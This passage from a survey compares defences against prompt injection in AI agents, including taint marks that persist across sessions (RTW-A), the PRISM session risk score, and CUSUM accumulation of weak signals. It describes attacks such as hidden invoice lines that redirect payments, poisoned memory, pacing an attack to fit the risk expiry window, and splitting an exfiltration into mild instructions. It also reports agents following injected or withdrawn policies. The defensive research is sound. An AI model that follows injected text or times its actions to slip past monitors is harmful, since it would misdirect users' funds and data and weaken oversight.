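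A more precise method may still reduce unnecessary restrictions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each step. It was trained to recognize which parts of the input the output used. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary "untrusted" labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them, and no attack got past a rule against consequential actions with untrusted labels.

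The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold, and an attacker can choose text that doesn't resemble them. Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can pay very little attention to an input that determines its output. Even without an attacker, if a session contained 50 real influences and Sightline missed each one independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

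### Coarse and fine marks in the invoice task

Suppose a designer gives the supplier's email a ChainCaps budget that allows display and saving but not payment. After the agent reads the email, the context budget no longer allows payment either. This restriction is too coarse for the task, because the agent can't pay even if it takes all the payment details from trusted records, with the account number from the company's own supplier list and the amount from the order file.

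With ELBA, a helper could read the email, compare the amount with the order file and return the account number in a sealed container. The main agent would keep its payment tool and could still pay other suppliers, but it couldn't use the sealed number to pay this one unless somebody endorsed the number.

PACT would refuse an account number from the email but accept one from the supplier list, if the company had marked that list as trusted. The agent could then pay the genuine supplier after reading the email, and could also quote the invoice in its confirmation.

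But this finer mark can miss the email's influence on the decision to pay. If the hidden line was an instruction to pay the same invoice twice, or to pay another supplier on the list, every argument could still come from a trusted record. Fan and colleagues say PACT doesn't cover these attacks. Tracing influence would catch them only if a monitor could determine why the model made the call, which NeuroTaint can only estimate afterwards. A limit of one payment per order would stop the second payment regardless of why the agent attempted it.

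## RTW-A: restrictions that follow content into later sessions

A new session starts with an empty context and full permissions, but the agent keeps its files and notes from earlier sessions. An attack stored in them can take effect in the new session, as in ClawMMU's example of a forged invoice. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case in which an agent saves the details of a hostile invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay that invoice on Tuesday. The agent reads nothing new from outside on Tuesday, so an exposure trigger that detects only new outside content won't fire.

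AgentDojo can't detect delayed attacks like this one because it resets the agent's state between tasks. Most of the results in the previous sections come from AgentDojo, so they apply to single sessions.

RTW-A, a defence published in May 2026, marks stored content as well as the context. An agent that loads untrusted notes in a later session faces the same restrictions as if it had just opened the email they came from.

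### From a stored file to a high-risk action

RTW-A aims to prevent three events from happening in this order:

1. Untrusted content ends up in a file or memory that the agent keeps.
2. The agent later reads that content back into its context.
3. The agent takes a high-risk action.

A high-risk action is one that could carry the attacker's influence further, such as sending a message, running a shell command, changing permissions or writing to a file that loads automatically. (The published list doesn't name payments, so a company would have to add them.)

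An agent may have a good reason for each step of an attack, and weeks can pass between steps. This makes fixed permissions a poor defence. When RTW-A's designers tried them on one agent system, turning off either messaging or file writing blocked only part of the attack. Blocking all of it required a minimal set of permissions, which left the agent unable to do its job.

In RTW-A, an agent's state becomes contaminated when untrusted text enters its context. The state stays contaminated until something outside the model clears it, and anything the model writes in the meantime also counts as untrusted. FIDES labels the context in much the same way, but RTW-A keeps the labels on files between sessions.

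RTW-A distinguishes between exposed and opaque reads of a file. An exposed read puts the file's text or a free-form summary of it into the agent's context, which contaminates the agent if the file is untrusted. In an opaque read, ordinary software examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or whether the format is valid. An agent can therefore have an untrusted file checked or compiled without becoming contaminated.

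### Four defences

RTW-A blocks an exposed read of an untrusted file while the agent has high-risk permissions. On Tuesday, an agent with the payment tool couldn't load Monday's notes, but an agent without any high-risk permissions could. SRFD similarly stopped a program from opening a low-level file while it had a high-level file open for writing.

RTW-A treats configuration files more strictly because many of them load automatically, which means that anything written to one will be read later. It seals the files that define the agent's identity and policies, so the agent can never change them while it runs. An administrator changes them through a separate channel, for example with a signed update.

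Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested ways to seal an agent's memory file on Linux. Removing write permission from the file stopped direct edits, but the agent could still delete or replace the file. Three stronger controls blocked all six methods the researchers tried for changing the file, but they also blocked an update that the owner had approved. This may be acceptable for configuration that rarely changes, but an agent has to update its memory as part of its work.

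RTW-A therefore splits memory into two stores. The model's notes and summaries go into a candidate store, which never loads automatically. Software moves an entry to the trusted store only if the entry meets all of these conditions:

- it follows a fixed format
- it comes from an allowed source
- it applies only where the policy permits
- its authority and lifetime are within set limits

The model can propose an entry but can't approve one. The format excludes free-form instructions, commands, changes to permissions and rules about contacting outsiders.

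A fixed format keeps out instructions but still allows false facts. For example, a well-formed entry could pair a supplier's name with the attacker's account number. Only the source check would reject it, and only if the policy doesn't accept invoices as a source. ClawMMU handles this case better because it traces the account number back to its origin before each payment.

The remaining defence covers text that the agent reads for the first time, such as a new email. An agent often can't avoid this, and there is no earlier write to a file for RTW-A to detect. It allows the read, marks the state as contaminated and then refuses high-risk actions or asks for approval. This is low water-mark demotion applied to an agent. A contaminated agent may still:

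- summarize, classify and extract information
- analyse local data
- write ordinary output files, which carry the untrusted mark

If the agent saved a draft payment in the invoice task, a later session with the payment tool couldn't load it unless something outside the model cleared it first.

### The theorem and its proof

RTW-A comes with a theorem that no content under an attacker's control can complete the three steps, however many files or agents it passes through. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

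- software outside the model checks every exposed read and every high-risk action
- marks last between sessions and stay with a file when its name changes
- the system can tell which files were clean at the start
- everything a contaminated model writes gets a mark, and the model can't remove it

The proof covers the two ways hostile text can reach the context. If the text comes from a file that received untrusted content earlier, RTW-A blocks the read. If it comes directly from outside, RTW-A allows the read but blocks any later high-risk action. The agent may save the text to another file, but that file is marked too, so RTW-A will block any attempt to reload it, and passing the text through a longer chain of files doesn't help the attacker.

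The running system is less strict than the proof. In the proof, RTW-A refuses every high-risk action by a contaminated agent, but the system may ask a person to approve one, and a mistaken approval can complete the attack. The formal rule also forbids any exposed read of a file after an untrusted write to it, but the system allows such a read if the agent has no high-risk permissions. This is safe only if the agent doesn't regain those permissions while the text is still in its context.

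### What the evaluation measured

RTW-A's designers applied the defences to one of the three open-source agent systems in their study. They report that this blocked every attack they had demonstrated and that the agents could still answer requests, read files, update memory and send messages.

The RTW-A paper doesn't report a task completion rate or a count of false triggers, and it leaves figures on delay for later publication. Without these numbers, the claim about ordinary work is hard to judge. Sending a reply is a high-risk action, so an agent that answers outside mail could send almost nothing without approval.

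Results for SPA give some idea of how much these restrictions might reduce task completion, although SPA's design is stricter. Like CaMeL, SPA fixes its plan before any tool runs. It stores results with their labels, and later planners see only a description of each result. Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that take several user requests, where later requests depend on stored results. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, but the task completion rate fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

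With the checks on, the agents still retrieved an earlier result 89.9% of the time when it was available and a later request needed it, compared with 95.4% with the checks off. Most of the drop came from plans that used untrusted results in actions requiring trusted data. A plan to pay Monday's invoice on Tuesday would be one example.

### When permissions can safely return

An agent that can never regain permissions eventually becomes useless for some work. *APPA* warns that without a proper way to recover, developers resort to fragile retries or improvised code. RTW-A restores permissions after a context reset or after a check by something other than the model. A, as defined in the first section, can safely grow again once the untrusted text and everything derived from it have left the context, or once a person or trusted software has cleared what remains.

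A context reset starts the model again without the untrusted text. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, tested this with three small open models that wrote programs after receiving a message containing hostile instructions. Retries that kept the message and the rejected program in the context produced a correct program with no unauthorised effects in at most 8.5% of cases. Retries from a clean context succeeded in 25% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

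A reset also discards information the agent may need. In a second set of tasks, the hostile message contained a detail that was necessary for the program. Dropping the whole message gave success rates of 14.5% to 46.5%. The researchers' method checked the message's claims against trusted records and copied only the confirmed values into the new context. This raised the rates to between 20.5% and 63.0%.

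Resuming an old session brings its earlier content back into context. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of agents with operating systems, found that command-line agents reload the saved conversation without checking whether anyone has altered it. The permission mode does not carry over, so if permissions were reduced only through that mode, the hostile text would return without the restriction.

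Files and memory need cleaning as well. Chen and colleagues found that backups stored out of the agent's reach could undo all eight kinds of damage they tested. But someone has to choose a backup from before the attack, and restoring it discards any legitimate changes made since. *ElephantAgent* (2026), a system that protects an agent's saved state, has the same drawback. If someone deletes its protected records, a restarted session must get fresh approval for the local content it starts from.

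### Why the model cannot clear itself

RTW-A accepts a signature, a fixed software check or a person's approval as evidence that the text an agent read was harmless, but never the model's own judgment. That judgment would come from the same contaminated context, and an attacker who can persuade the model to make a payment may also be able to persuade it that a malicious email is safe. Approval here is a form of endorsement, so it carries the risks described for Prudentia.

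Agents also make mistakes when they clean up their own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, planted harmful rules in the memories of agents with 24 combinations of software and model. They then asked each agent to compare its memory with authoritative files and correct anything unsafe. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful rule in 86.3% of cases where it had taken hold. In just 56.1% of those cases, they did so without losing any of the good memories they were supposed to keep. The results ranged from 21% to 93%.

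Automatic scanners may do worse when a planted memory looks like an ordinary fact. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent memory, reports a test with 30 poisoned entries that scored each clean-up method from 0 to 1 on removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back. Content scanners scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. Scores were higher for tracking where entries came from and rolling back changes. If an instruction was part of an otherwise genuine memory, no automatic method could remove it without destroying the genuine fact, so the proposed system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

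### Returning tools on the next turn

*Taint-Triggered Turn-Scoped Tool Downgrade with Attachment-to-Execution Provenance Audit* (Assuncao, 2026) proposes restoring permissions much sooner. It is a defensive publication, which puts an idea on public record so that nobody can later patent it. If a user's message brings in a new untrusted attachment, the agent can only read and view content during that turn. It can't write files or run commands, whoever the user is. The agent regains these abilities automatically on the next turn without an attachment.

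This would cause users little inconvenience. Someone could attach an invoice, read the agent's summary and tell the agent to continue without seeing an approval prompt. It also stops an attack that depends on the agent acting immediately.

But the invoice's text is normally still in the context on the next turn. If a hidden line tells the agent to wait for the user's next message before acting, the agent can carry out the instruction as soon as it regains access to its tools. Dongol's email agent failed for the same reason.

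Assuncao's design keeps a notice around the attachment's text saying that the text is data, not instructions. The software adds the notice again whenever it reloads or shortens the conversation, so neither step can remove it. However, the notice only warns the model. A log links each attempted action to the attachments that may have caused it, which helps investigators afterwards. Stronger protection would require keeping the tools off until the attachment and anything derived from it had left the context.

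### Withdrawn memories that still guide agents

Restoring an agent's permissions based on an owner's approval raises the question of what happens if the owner later withdraws that approval. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied a similar problem, without an attacker, in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. Many memory systems mark outdated records as invalid but keep them for the history, and the researchers tested whether agents still act on those records.

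The experiment used five memory systems loaded with pairs of policies. In one pair, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one prohibited this. An agent then received an ordinary question, retrieved records from memory and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

Two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, could return both policies to the application with the withdrawn one marked as invalid. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it after the researchers changed one setting. Both ranked the withdrawn policy above its replacement every time. The agents received only the text of the records, without the invalid mark, and chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

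Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%, because the models couldn't tell which facts were outdated. Filtering the agents' chosen actions reduced it to 18.1%, and removing invalid records before the agent read them reduced it to zero. With mem0, the number of unsafe actions in 810 trials was either zero or 341, depending on a single setting.

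The filter worked less well once agents saved their own decisions. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent that had followed the withdrawn policy recorded its decision in memory. The system treated the new record as a current fact, so it had no invalid mark. When the researchers stored these decisions directly, three later agents on related tasks chose the unsafe action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of cases, even with the filter on. When Graphiti processed the decisions as usual, it discarded most of them, and the rates were 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8%.

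A second agent offers little protection if it reads the same memory without the filter. Shen and colleagues asked a reviewing agent what the policy required, without showing it the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 cases. When the filter applied to every agent's reads, neither agent chose the unsafe action in any of the 810 runs.

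RTW-A's marks wouldn't catch this problem, because the old policy was genuine and trusted when the agent first read it. The same could happen if a company approves a supplier's account number in March and withdraws the approval in April, because any note the agent made in March to pay that account would remain. For the withdrawal to take effect, the memory system has to link each note to the approval behind it and check that approval again before the agent uses the note.

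## OpenClaw PRISM: a session risk score that rises and expires

RTW-A restricts an agent after any untrusted read, even a harmless one, whereas a session risk score restricts it only after something looks like an attack. Software adds up the suspicious events in a session to get the score, and restricts the agent further as the score passes each threshold.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes this kind of risk score for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people mostly control through chat apps. PRISM, released in March 2026, is a plugin, so operators don't have to change the agent's own code.

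### How PRISM gathers evidence

PRISM can check or act at ten points. Two come before the model reads anything, one when a message arrives and one when OpenClaw builds the prompt. One comes just before each tool call, and two come after it, when the tool returns its result and when OpenClaw stores that result. Two more cover outgoing messages. The last three are when the agent starts a helper, when the session ends and when OpenClaw starts up.

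At several of these points, PRISM applies text rules. It first undoes common disguises, such as invisible characters, and then scores the text for suspicious patterns. These include phrases that tell the model to ignore its instructions, requests for passwords, and commands that misuse tools.

If a tool result looks suspicious, PRISM can also send it to a scanner, a separate program that may use a language model as a second check. The scanner rates the text as benign, suspicious or malicious, and a bad rating adds to the risk score. The model is used only for cases in the middle, because text that the rules classify as harmless never reaches it and the scanner rates very high-scoring text as malicious without it.

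PRISM keeps a risk score for each conversation and another for each session. Suspicious incoming messages raise the conversation score, while suspicious prompts and tool results raise the session score. PRISM blocks outgoing messages when the conversation score is high and removes tools when the session score is high. Li separates the scores so that unrelated sessions don't share risk just because they use the same chat channel. As a result, a hostile web page raises only the session score and doesn't count toward the block on outgoing messages. PRISM still searches those messages for suspicious text and known patterns of secrets, such as access keys.

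### Three thresholds

At the first threshold, PRISM warns the model in the prompt not to obey instructions in fetched content or tool results. At the second, it blocks high-risk tools. At the third, it also stops the agent from starting new helpers.

Because of this order, an agent between the second and third thresholds has lost its high-risk tools but can still pass the work to a helper, which may start with a clean score. Blocking helpers at the second threshold would prevent this.

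None of the three steps asks a person for approval. An approval request could come between the warning and the block, because the check before a tool call can also pause the call. In an example in OpenClaw's *Building plugins*, a person has 60 seconds to approve a shell command. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends a longer series of responses: giving a warning and asking what the user intends, then asking for extra confirmations, then switching to a more cautious model, and finally ending the session.

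Li doesn't publish PRISM's thresholds, but *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) gives figures for a related design that scores each request from 0 to 100. At its standard setting, the software allows requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a higher authority, and refuses those that score 70 or more. A recent refusal adds 20 points to later requests, so a request that would otherwise score 25 scores 45 and goes to the higher authority. After three refusals in ten minutes, the software temporarily blocks further requests, whatever their scores.

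### How risk expires

PRISM gives each record of risk an expiry time and regularly deletes expired ones. A session can therefore regain permissions without a context reset or anyone's approval.

For an invented example session, suppose the warning starts at 30 points, the block on high-risk tools at 60 and the block on helpers at 90, and each signal expires after 30 minutes.

| Time | Event | Score | Response |
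|---|---|---:|---|
| 10:00 | A web page tells the model to ignore its instructions (+35) | 35 | Warning |
| 10:10 | The scanner fails to check a second page (+10) | 45 | Warning |
| 10:15 | A tool result contains disguised text (+25) | 70 | High-risk tools blocked |
| 10:20 | Another result contains disguised text (+25) | 95 | New helpers blocked too |
| 10:30 | The first signal expires (−35) | 60 | High-risk tools still blocked |
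| 10:40 | The second signal expires (−10) | 50 | Warning |
| 10:45 | The third signal expires (−25) | 25 | None |
| 10:50 | The last signal expires (−25) | 0 | None |

The agent gets its high-risk tools back at 10:40 because time has passed, even if nobody has found the session to be safe. PRISM removes suspicious text from tool results before OpenClaw stores them for later prompts. But if its rules missed part of a hostile passage, that part may still be in the context when the agent regains the tools, as in Dongol's email-handling agent. Li also acknowledges that an attacker can pace the attack to suit the expiry time.

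The length of the window matters as much as the thresholds. *ClawSentry* (2026), which describes another monitor, uses a 300-second window for high-risk events in its benchmark settings. If signals expired that quickly in the invented session, the score would never exceed 35 and the agent would keep all its tools.

Risk that never expires avoids this problem but can permanently disable an agent. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) tests a design whose risk state doesn't decay. After an attack meant only to trigger the design's lasting restriction, none of the test runs kept full function.

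An operator can configure PRISM to save its risk scores and reload them when OpenClaw restarts. Without this setting, a crash or an update would clear a suspicious session's score and restore its access to tools. PRISM also clears the score when a session ends normally. A later session therefore starts at zero even if it opens a hostile file saved in the earlier one, and PRISM has to recognise the hostile text again.

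When a scanner fails, PRISM deliberately adds a limited amount of risk, such as the 10 points at 10:10, and lets the agent continue. If it blocked the agent at every failure, a slow scanner could stop all work. If it ignored failures, suspicious text could pass without a second check. One failure has little effect by itself, but it can push an already suspicious session over a threshold.

### The invoice task without a signal

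Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's email is a polite request to use a new account number because the company has changed banks. It contains no command, password request or instruction to ignore anything, so it may not match any of the scanner's rules. If it doesn't, the text never reaches the scanner's model, the score stays at zero, and the agent keeps the payment tool and pays the attacker.

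FIDES and RTW-A would both have restricted the agent here, but they would also have restricted it if the email had come from an honest supplier. A designer who prefers PRISM for that reason still needs a fixed rule for payments, such as a check against the list of suppliers' account numbers. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a risk score can determine whether a permitted action needs approval or extra logging, but must not replace fixed checks on limits that nobody may break.

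### What the tests measured

Li wrote 110 test cases by hand (60 attacks and 50 harmless cases) and calls the results preliminary. Different parts of PRISM ran on different cases.

With no language model available, PRISM correctly classified 15 of 30 test texts as hostile or harmless, one fewer than if it had flagged every text as hostile. The published rates imply that it caught 10 of the 16 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of the 14 harmless texts.

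In a second run, the test software supplied verdicts that Li had written into some of the cases, in place of a real model's. The scanner then got 26 of 30 cases right. It caught every attack but flagged four harmless texts, which scored so high on the rules that the scanner never consulted the model. This run shows that PRISM uses a verdict properly when it receives one, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would give the right verdict.

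The policy checks got all 33 of their cases right, including 18 attacks. They refuse dangerous commands, calls from unauthorised users and calls to forbidden tools. They follow fixed rules, so they don't need to recognise hostile text or add up risk.

The most informative run used a real model, the small, open qwen3:8b, on 80 cases. The table shows how many cases each version blocked.

| Version | Attacks blocked (of 44) | Harmless cases blocked (of 36) |
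|---|---:|---:|
| No PRISM | 0 | 0 |
| Text rules only | 18 | 8 |
| Plugin without a working scanner | 20 | 7 |
| Plugin with scanner | 24 | 5 |
| Full PRISM | 42 | 5 |

The full system blocked 95.5% of attacks, but the last increase, from 24 blocked attacks to 42, came entirely from the 18 attacks that the policy checks handle. Adding the scanner blocked four more attacks and reduced mistakes by two. Some of those mistakes happened because the plugin raises the session's risk score when the scanner isn't working, which made it block harmless training material that quoted an attack.

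The harmless cases also include 15 ordinary tool calls that the plugin had no reason to stop. The plugin with the scanner wrongly blocked 5 of the other 21 harmless cases, or 24%. Li chose some of those 21 because they were difficult, so this rate would probably be lower in everyday use.

The model was slow. At least 5% of cases took 12.5 seconds or more with the scanner, while 95% took less than a millisecond without it.

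None of these runs isolated the value of adding up risk. Li lists an experiment that would, in which PRISM judges each message independently, but the test software has no such version. Some attacks could be blocked only after the scanner had raised the session's risk. In those cases the score carried a warning from one check to a later one, but a single strong signal could have raised the score enough to do that. Whether several weak signals together are good evidence depends on how often they occur together in harmless sessions, and Li didn't measure that.

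The tests also replayed scripted steps instead of running a complete OpenClaw agent, so they didn't measure a task completion rate. Li doesn't appear to have published a later version, and no independent test of PRISM seems to exist.

### What blocking a list of tools removes

PRISM's second threshold protects the user only if blocking the high-risk tools also blocks their effects. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, examined this by having a commercial coding agent list its tools and what each could do. The agent had 143 tools, 43 visible at the start of the session and 100 it could load later. Takashita sorted the tools' effects into ten kinds, from writing a file to contacting a person, and found that the 43 visible tools already covered all ten.

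For each kind of effect, Takashita worked out what would happen if the agent lost every named tool that could produce it but kept the shell. Five kinds remained possible:

- writing files
- starting programs
- reaching the network
- changing the code repository
- reading secrets stored in the session's environment

The other five effects were changing an outside service, publishing, contacting a person, starting another agent and scheduling later work. The shell couldn't do these because it lacked the credentials. If it had had them, removing the named tools might not have stopped these effects either. Removing only the shell stopped one kind of effect, reading secrets, because other tools could still produce the others.

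The audit shows why a designer should list the effects to prevent before choosing which tools to block. It doesn't show that the product was unsafe, because it left out the permission system that can refuse individual calls. It also covers only one session, and the agent classified its tools from their descriptions.

OpenClaw's own tool settings have the same limitation. They filter tools by name and don't inspect what a shell command does, so an agent without its file-writing tools can still change files through the shell, according to OpenClaw's *sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*. For a read-only agent, OpenClaw advises also blocking the tools that run programs, or enforcing the restriction with a sandbox or another boundary on the computer.

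PRISM does more than filter by name. It checks shell commands against lists of allowed programs and dangerous patterns. It also checks file paths, but only as text, so it can miss a protected file that has a second name. Li therefore doesn't describe PRISM as a sandbox.

A sandbox can have gaps too. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while the file and web tools run outside it under separate permission rules, so blocking a website in the sandbox doesn't block it for the web tool. To put everything behind one boundary, a user has to run the whole of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox software. A system that combined a risk score with such a boundary would have to tighten the boundary during the session as well as remove tools from the agent's list.

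## An experiment in adding up weak signs of attack

Li's tests of PRISM left open whether several weak signals together are good evidence of an attack. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) tested this with attacks split into mild instructions scattered through a long session. For example, a coding agent might read an instruction to copy its work to an outside server when it finishes, later the server's address, and later still an instruction to include a file of passwords. No single instruction looks alarming, but an agent that follows all of them sends the passwords to the attacker.

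### The cumulative sum

Corll used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to detect changes in a series of measurements. A detector scores each event in the session, such as a message or a tool result, from 0 to 1. Software then updates a running total:

New total = max(0, old total + this event's score − baseline).

The baseline is a typical score for a harmless event. Corll used the median, about 0.43 in the main tests, and set the alarm level for single events at 0.50. The table shows the running total for three invented series of four events.

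| Scores of the four events | Total after each event |
|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 |
| 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.48, 0.38, 0.48, 0.38 | 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0 |

No event in the table reaches 0.50, so a detector that checked each event separately would raise no alarm. Four consecutive events at 0.48 add 0.20 to the total because each is 0.05 above the baseline. Four at 0.41 add nothing, since they are below the baseline and the total can't go below zero. In the last series, each quiet event cancels what the event before it added. PRISM's score falls only when a signal expires, whereas a CUSUM total falls with every quiet event, however little time has passed.

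The floor at zero keeps an attacker from using a long harmless opening to offset later suspicious events. But the method helps only within a narrow range of scores, because an event must score above 0.43 to add anything and at 0.50 it sets off an alarm by itself.

### Keeping the attack writer away from the detector

Corll used one system to write the test attacks and another to score them, because a writing system with access to the detector's scores could revise each attack until the detector missed it, making the test uninformative. A language model rated each draft instead, and the writing system revised the draft until the model rated it mild, up to a limit of six revisions.

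The test used a different kind of detector, which had two parts. One classified text by short runs of characters, and the other compared it with a stored set of known attacks. The event's score was the higher of the two outputs. The attack writer never saw these scores, and Corll did not change the detector after seeing the results.

An inserted passage could also get a low score because it contained no instruction. To rule this out, a separate language model rejected any passage without a specific instruction tied to an action the agent had taken, such as copying code to a particular server.

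Corll added the passages to records of finished runs from AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks require an agent to change its plan. As a control, Corll added the same number of harmless passages, which fitted the task equally well, to other runs. Some sessions have high totals even before the insertions, so Corll measured how much the insertions raised each session's highest total. Without this step, the attack sessions in one test would have looked suspicious even with no attack in them.

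### Concentrated attacks

Corll first tried the method on nine existing attacks and 40 harmless sessions, without inserting anything. These attacks were concentrated, meaning that a single event often looked suspicious.

The results use AUC, the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 harmless cases tend to score higher than attacks. Because AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, a detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at the one an operator picks.

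Scoring single events gave an AUC of 0.766. Ranking sessions by their highest CUSUM total gave 0.858, a gain of 0.092 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.155).

Most of this gain didn't require adding up scores. Ranking sessions by their highest single score gave 0.828, about two-thirds of the way from 0.766 to 0.858. The remaining difference of 0.031 had an interval from −0.033 to 0.100, so the data don't show that CUSUM was better than looking at the worst event. Part of the gain may also come from a change in what was ranked, since 0.766 is the result for ranking events and the other two figures are for ranking whole sessions.

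### Spread-out attacks

The next test is closer to the premise of session scoring. Corll inserted four mild instructions into each of six sessions in which an agent's task was to copy code repositories or send code to a server. One of the 24 instructions scored above 0.50, so Corll no longer counted its session as a spread-out attack. The checking model rejected another session. That left four attack sessions to compare with six harmless controls.

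The four attacks raised the highest total by 0.008, 0.033, 0.051 and 0.143, compared with a median rise of 0.015 for the controls. When each attack is paired with each control, the attack shows the larger rise in 17 of the 24 pairs, an AUC of 0.708. Using the highest single score instead of the highest total gives an AUC of 0.417, so one conspicuous instruction can't explain the result. This is the experiment's best evidence that weak signs can add up.

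The evidence is still thin. Two of the controls each raised the total by a larger amount than three of the four attacks did. The four attack sessions also come from only three tasks, and Corll found no ready source of more. Running other AI models on the same three tasks would produce more sessions, but they would share the same structure, so they wouldn't be independent evidence. With three attack tasks and six controls, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 84.

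In a second setting, with file downloads, file paths and shopping, the AUC was 0.167. Three attack sessions remained after the checks, and their inserted instructions did not raise the highest total at all. The harmless passages used as controls raised it by a median of 0.0235, so they looked more like an attack than the real attack instructions did.

### Why adding up can't create a difference

In the second setting, the detector scored nearly every event at about 0.42, whether it was hostile or harmless, so no way of adding the scores could have separated the two.

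The reason is easiest to see with a plain sum. Suppose hostile events score d higher than harmless ones on average, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ. After n independent events, the expected difference between the sums is n × d, but the random variation in each sum grows only to √n × σ. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore:

√n × d / σ.

If d is 0.02 and σ is 0.04, the ratio is 0.5 for one event and 2 for sixteen, so adding up events makes a weak difference clear. If d is zero, the ratio is zero for any number of events. The floor in CUSUM changes the exact figures, but CUSUM still can't separate two series of scores that follow the same pattern.

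A different baseline doesn't help either. Corll tried values from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none at which the hostile insertions added more than the harmless ones. Almost every event scores above 0.25, so with that baseline a session's total mostly measured its length, even though the totals seemed to separate attacks well (AUC 0.889). A monitor with that setting would take tools away from agents for working on long tasks.

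A better detector could supply the missing difference, but it would also reduce the benefit of using CUSUM. When Corll replaced part of the detector with a stronger version, CUSUM's gain over single events on the concentrated attacks shrank from 0.137 to 0.092.

### SafeDream: scores that depend on earlier turns

Results from chat conversations look more favourable. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies users who lead a chat model, over several turns, into giving a harmful answer it should refuse. Their system reads the model's internal activations at each turn and estimates the risk r that the model is giving way. It converts r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), so that strong evidence counts for more. A risk of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. CUSUM then adds up these values, with the average for harmless conversations as the baseline.

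SafeDream raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper level. When the total is in a middle zone just below that level, the system simulates eight continuations of the conversation with user messages from past attacks and eight with messages from harmless chats, each three turns long. If the total rises much more in the attack versions than in the harmless ones, it raises the alarm early. Without the harmless versions for comparison, false alarms increased from 7.9% to 25.6%.

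SafeDream's AUC was between 0.908 and 0.915 on three collections of conversations, and it wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. At that rate, most alarms would be false where attacks are rare. On average, the alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave a harmful answer.

CUSUM lowered the share of attacks SafeDream caught from 93.8% to 88.7% and made it catch them later, but it also cut false alarms from 13.8% to 7.9%. For an agent, fewer false alarms would mean fewer sessions in which it lost its tools for no reason.

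These results are consistent with Corll's. When Yan and colleagues replaced the part of SafeDream that reads turns in order with one that treats each turn separately, the AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.517, close to guessing. Shuffling the turns reduced it to 0.633. Much of the evidence was in the order of the messages, and SafeDream's score for a turn already takes the earlier turns into account, so CUSUM had a real difference to add up.

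The method also benefits from a setting in which the attacker is the user and needs several turns to wear down the model's resistance, which gives it several signs to add up. The invoice task involves prompt injection instead, so the user is honest and the attacker needs only one line in one email. SafeDream also requires access to the model's activations, which a company using a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Yan and colleagues tested it on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

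### Conversational risk accumulation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* gives the name conversational risk accumulation to cases in which every turn is acceptable but the conversation as a whole is not. For example, a user might ask for harmless facts about a person until the answers are enough to find them. The framework tracks three signals:

- how far the conversation has moved from its original topic
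- how much it has revealed about particular people and organisations
- whether the model is refusing less often

A weighted average of the three signals performed poorly. On 240 artificial conversations of equal length, half of them attacks, its AUC was 0.598. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. A small neural network that processed the signals turn by turn, along with a few other measurements, had an AUC of 0.993 and flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones.

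Part of that success came from memorising the test's wording. After the researchers used a language model to paraphrase the templates behind the conversations and retrained the network, its AUC was 0.829 and it flagged 42.5% of harmless conversations. Another version of the network, trained to ignore which type of attack it was seeing, kept an AUC of 0.919 on both sets.

Neither version reliably detected types of attack that were missing from its training. In the original test, the first network's AUC on an unseen type was 1.000 for attacks that gradually wear down refusals, 0.447 for requests split into fragments, and 0.000 for gathering facts about a person. An AUC of zero means every harmless conversation scored higher than every attack. The harmless conversations in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the name-detection software found more names in them than in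 the attacks, which used invented people.

The networks did better at ranking attacks written by people above harmless chats, with AUCs of 0.919 and 0.929 on 750 attacks and 222 chats. But at the threshold set on artificial conversations, the first network caught only 20.7% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of the harmless chats.

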